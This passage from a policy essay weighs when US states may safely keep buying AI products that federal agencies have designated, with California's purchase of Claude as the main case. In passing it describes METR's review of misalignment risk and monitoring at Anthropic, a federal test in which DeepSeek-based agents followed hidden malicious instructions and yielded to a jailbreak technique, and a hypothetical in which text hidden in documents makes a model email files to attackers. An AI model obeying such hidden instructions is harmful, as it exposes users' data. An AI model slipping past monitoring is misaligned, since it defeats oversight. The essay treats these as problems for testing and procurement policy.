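State officials rarely see the intelligence behind a federal warning. Deeks and Eichensehr, who favor a role for states, concede that the federal government is usually the best source of intelligence about Chinese threats and sometimes the only one. State and local officials may also be easier to manipulate. Federal officials get CIA briefings before they travel to China, but state and local officials often don't. American intelligence officials have warned that Beijing is cultivating local governments as its influence in Washington declines. Such a campaign would have a natural goal in a looser state rule that kept a Chinese vendor in business.

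This argument is strong when the concern is foreign control and much weaker otherwise. Any state could follow the Anthropic dispute from the public court record. Secrecy can also hide a weak case, because when federal officials won't explain a designation, a state can't tell whether they have strong evidence or none.

A state's purchasing mistake can harm people outside the state, because state and federal systems are connected. An attacker who enters a county network through a flawed product might be able to reach police or tax records. In 2026 a coordinated cyberattack disrupted water utilities in several states, according to SC Media's *California launches AI cybersecurity initiative amid growing threats* (2026). States that copy one another's purchases could share a weakness that lets one attack succeed in all of them.

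Federal agencies can limit this danger through their rules for shared data. How far the danger spreads also depends on what is wrong with the product. Malicious code can spread from one network to another, whereas a model's refusal to help plan a drone strike does not.

Differing rules may let vendors play one government against another. Bloomberg Government's *California AI Order's Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up* (2026), an opinion article, describes California as bringing back a vendor that Washington had shut out, and foresees up to 50 states with conflicting purchasing standards. That overstates Newsom's order, which does not itself set vendor standards. Morgan Lewis makes the more modest point that companies selling to both governments may face uncertainty.

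Differing vendor rules affect safety and security mainly through the income that state contracts give a vendor. If the vendor's product has a flaw, that income reduces the pressure to fix it, though a state can counter this by refusing to renew the contract until the flaw is repaired. If the vendor is defending a safeguard, the same income helps it resist federal pressure, which is good or bad depending on the safeguard.

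Contradictory advice may also weaken a justified warning. A small California school district has nobody to judge between federal and state advice, and may believe whichever lets it keep cheap software. Some local buyers ignore federal warnings even when no state disputes them, as they did when they kept buying equipment covered by section 889.

Federal officials weaken their warnings when they use the same label for spyware and for a dispute over contract terms. Buyers who think the label was misused against Anthropic may doubt it later when a threat is real. A state that rejects one designation can limit this harm by explaining why and stating which other federal warnings it still follows.

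The Pentagon's supporters argue that the military may be unable to trust a vendor even if its technology has no flaw and it has no foreign ties. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. The brief argued that a vendor able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. This argument is strong in the case of a commander who learns during a mission that a model will not help and has no time to install another. The day after Lin's judgment, Thayer (2026), a senior fellow at the institute, wrote in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company cannot expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". He argued that officials accountable to the public should set the terms of war.

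A buyer with this worry can choose another supplier without declaring the first one a security risk. The trade groups represented in the TechNet brief add that the government has relied on ordinary commercial terms for decades. Thayer's appeal to accountability also supports the states, because California's elected officials answer to voters for how state agencies work. By his reasoning, those officials should decide whether to accept a vendor's limits. His worry would apply to a state only where those limits block something state officials want to do, as might happen if a police department wanted to use an AI model for surveillance that the vendor forbids.

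### Whether a state security officer can judge an AI vendor

Outside experts find it hard to assess an AI company even with its cooperation. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risks of advanced AI, examined a claim from Anthropic's August 2026 report on its own models. Anthropic had claimed that the models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of goals their developers did not intend. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing.

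METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, rather than because of the company's safeguards. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A state officer who read only the public version would not have seen those examples.

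Akinai (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, a Japanese news report, that in October Anthropic began giving six METR staff members nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team, along with company hardware and office space. The access helped, but doubt remained about the company's mid-July models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that catastrophic risks from these models were low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

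Outsiders still can't check much of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the assessors found most informative so that it wouldn't help competitors. Researchers at both organizations were also unsure how to interpret much of that evidence. California's security officer can't expect to have six specialists inside one vendor, let alone inside every vendor that a federal agency designates.

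Most state purchases raise easier questions than the one METR was judging, which was whether a company's most advanced models could cause a catastrophe. A state officer needs to know whether a particular product, set up the way the state will use it, leaks medical records, obeys instructions hidden in a document or wrongly rejects benefit claims. A competent team can test for these failures without seeing the vendor's internal research. The officer can also read the vendor's contract and compare its restrictions with what each agency does.

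Many states may lack such a team. ITIF warns that state authorities may struggle to trace foreign ownership and may not have the budget to pay someone else to do it. The 2021 infrastructure law gave the states a combined $1 billion in cybersecurity grants over four years and required them to pass at least 80 percent on to local governments. In September 2025 the federal government stopped funding the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, a nonprofit that sends threat warnings to state and local offices. The center now charges them for membership.

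California can do more than most states. In August 2026 Governor Newsom announced an AI cybersecurity officer for every state agency and a central program that uses AI to find flaws, harden networks and respond to attacks, partly because he saw too little federal support. This work overlaps only partly with judging AI vendors. A team that protects networks can look for stolen passwords and unpatched servers, but it needs other skills to measure how often a model invents a reason to deny someone benefits.

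States can share some of the work of checking vendors' security. GovRAMP, a nonprofit that began as StateRAMP, verifies the security of cloud services for state and local governments. Independent assessors check whether a vendor meets security controls published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. Any participating government can rely on the result, so a small city gets an assessment it could not have afforded alone.

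These controls cover areas such as encryption, data access, and breach response. They are useful for cloud-based AI services, but a vendor could meet them and still sell a model that follows an attacker's hidden instructions. They also do not show whether a foreign government could compel the vendor, or whether the vendor's terms of use suit a particular agency.

In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, published an evaluation of several DeepSeek models. It found that AI agents built on the most secure of them were, on average, 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from their task. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, that DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American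 models.

A state considering DeepSeek could use these results more easily than a general warning about China, and university researchers could run similar tests on the downloadable models. But the tests measured weaknesses in particular versions, which newer ones have replaced, and they could not show whether Beijing would order the company to exploit those weaknesses. A state that wants an independent check on federal judgments should not rely solely on federal testers, because even an honest evaluation depends on which vendors the testers choose and which models they use for comparison.

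### Where differing is safest

The risk depends on whether a state's rule is looser or stricter than the federal designation, as well as on what the two disagree about. A state that wrongly refuses a safe vendor harms mainly that vendor and its own budget, but wrongly keeping a dangerous one may put its residents and other governments at risk. How much caution a looser rule needs therefore depends on which of the three meanings the designation has.

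| Basis of the designation | Evidence a state would need | Likely harm if the state wrongly keeps buying | Safety of a looser state rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical flaw | Tests of the version it uses, and details of any known attack | Stolen data or faulty decisions, possibly spreading to connected systems | Safe only where tests show that the flaw does not affect the state's use |
| Foreign control | Ownership records, foreign law and often secret intelligence | Spying or sabotage that may begin years later, without warning | Usually unsafe without federal evidence |
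| Dispute over terms of use | The contract, the vendor's policies and a list of the agency's tasks | Refused or interrupted work, mostly in the agency that bought the product | Usually safe for ordinary civilian work |

States can most safely differ from the federal government when the dispute is over terms of use. State officials can read the same terms as the Pentagon, and they know their own work better than the Pentagon does. If they are wrong, most of the harm will fall on the agency that bought the product, and it can switch suppliers. The risk is greater for an emergency service that can't tolerate an AI model refusing a request, so a fire department might sensibly want a second model ready even if the parks department doesn't.

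A looser state rule is far riskier when the concern is foreign control, because a vendor's good behavior so far proves little. A company may treat its customers honestly for years and then receive an order it can't refuse. State officials would also be betting, with less information, that federal intelligence agencies had misjudged another government. A state would be wiser to follow the warning while asking for the evidence, unless it can show that the product never sends data out and that outsiders can't alter it.

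States can test for many technical flaws but may not know how attackers exploit them. A flaw that matters in one office may also be harmless in another. For example, if a model can be tricked into emailing files to strangers, an agency might still use it to summarize public documents on a computer without email.

By this standard, California's purchase of Claude for civilian offices is one of the safer kinds of disagreement, because the designation arose mainly from a dispute over terms of use. If federal testers later reported a technical flaw in a Claude model, the state's earlier disagreement with the Pentagon would be no reason to dismiss the finding, and the security officer should examine the evidence from the beginning.

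### Remedies

Federal and state officials can disagree more safely if they share evidence. Deeks and Eichensehr propose security briefings for state officials and a standing federal-state working group on sanctions, export controls and investment reviews. The group could also hear complaints about the cost of federal measures. ITIF suggests that the National Governors Association arrange for the Department of Homeland Security to help states assess foreign ownership. Either arrangement could easily cover vendor exclusions.

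Shared evidence would help states most in judging foreign control, which they know least about. But federal officials would choose what to share, and an official trying to justify a doubtful designation might leave out the evidence against it. States would have more protection if briefings had to include the main points of disagreement within the federal government. Some state officials would need security clearances, and they could not tell the public what had persuaded them.

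Publishing reasons is cheaper and better suited to disputes over terms of use. Federal officials could state which of the three problems they had found, what evidence they could release, and which uses it affected. California's security officer could do the same. DLA Piper (2026) points out that the officer's review is a continuing duty. Requiring the officer to review each designation within 60 days and publish a short explanation would make the review much more useful to local buyers. Some details would have to stay secret because they would help attackers or reveal a vendor's confidential work, but the officer could still identify what was left out.

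Common tests would be the best remedy for technical flaws. States could extend a shared scheme such as GovRAMP to cover hidden instructions, data leaks and unauthorized actions by AI agents, starting from the Commerce Department's evaluations, so that many governments could use the same results. ITIF also praises a Georgia proposal for the state technology authority to keep a current list of components that pose a security threat, which would keep a state from banning whole categories of harmless goods. Testers would have to repeat their work when a vendor released a new model, the fees could discourage small companies, and no test would reveal a secret order from a foreign government.

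A state could also use time-limited waivers that let named agencies keep an excluded product for particular uses. A waiver might last 180 days, keep the product away from federal data, and end unless an officer renewed it after looking at new evidence. This would give the state time without making a temporary judgment permanent. Officials might renew waivers out of habit, and the easiest safeguard would be to publish each renewal with its reasons.

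Some state laws already go further by ending when a federal official objects. Minnesota's law requiring the state to sell its direct holdings in Russian and Belarusian securities lapses if the president certifies that such laws interfere with foreign policy. Deeks and Eichensehr think that a clause like this makes courts less likely to strike down a state law, though the judge in New Jersey's Kyocera case was not persuaded that tying a law to federal sanctions kept it from conflicting with them. For vendor waivers, such a clause would have the serious drawback that a defense secretary who had designated a company in retaliation could end a state's waiver with a signature. The state could instead agree to suspend a waiver when a federal agency provided evidence of a danger to a connected network, and let its own officer decide in all other cases.

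Suppose a federal agency reported that text hidden in documents could make an American company's AI model send files to an attacker. Under such a system, the agency would give the states its test along with the warning. California's officer would run the test on the versions in state offices and might find that the attack worked on an assistant with access to email but could do no harm through a public chatbot without access to files. The state would suspend the assistant, give the chatbot a 180-day waiver and publish both results. When the vendor released a fix, the officer would rerun the test before allowing the assistant back into use.
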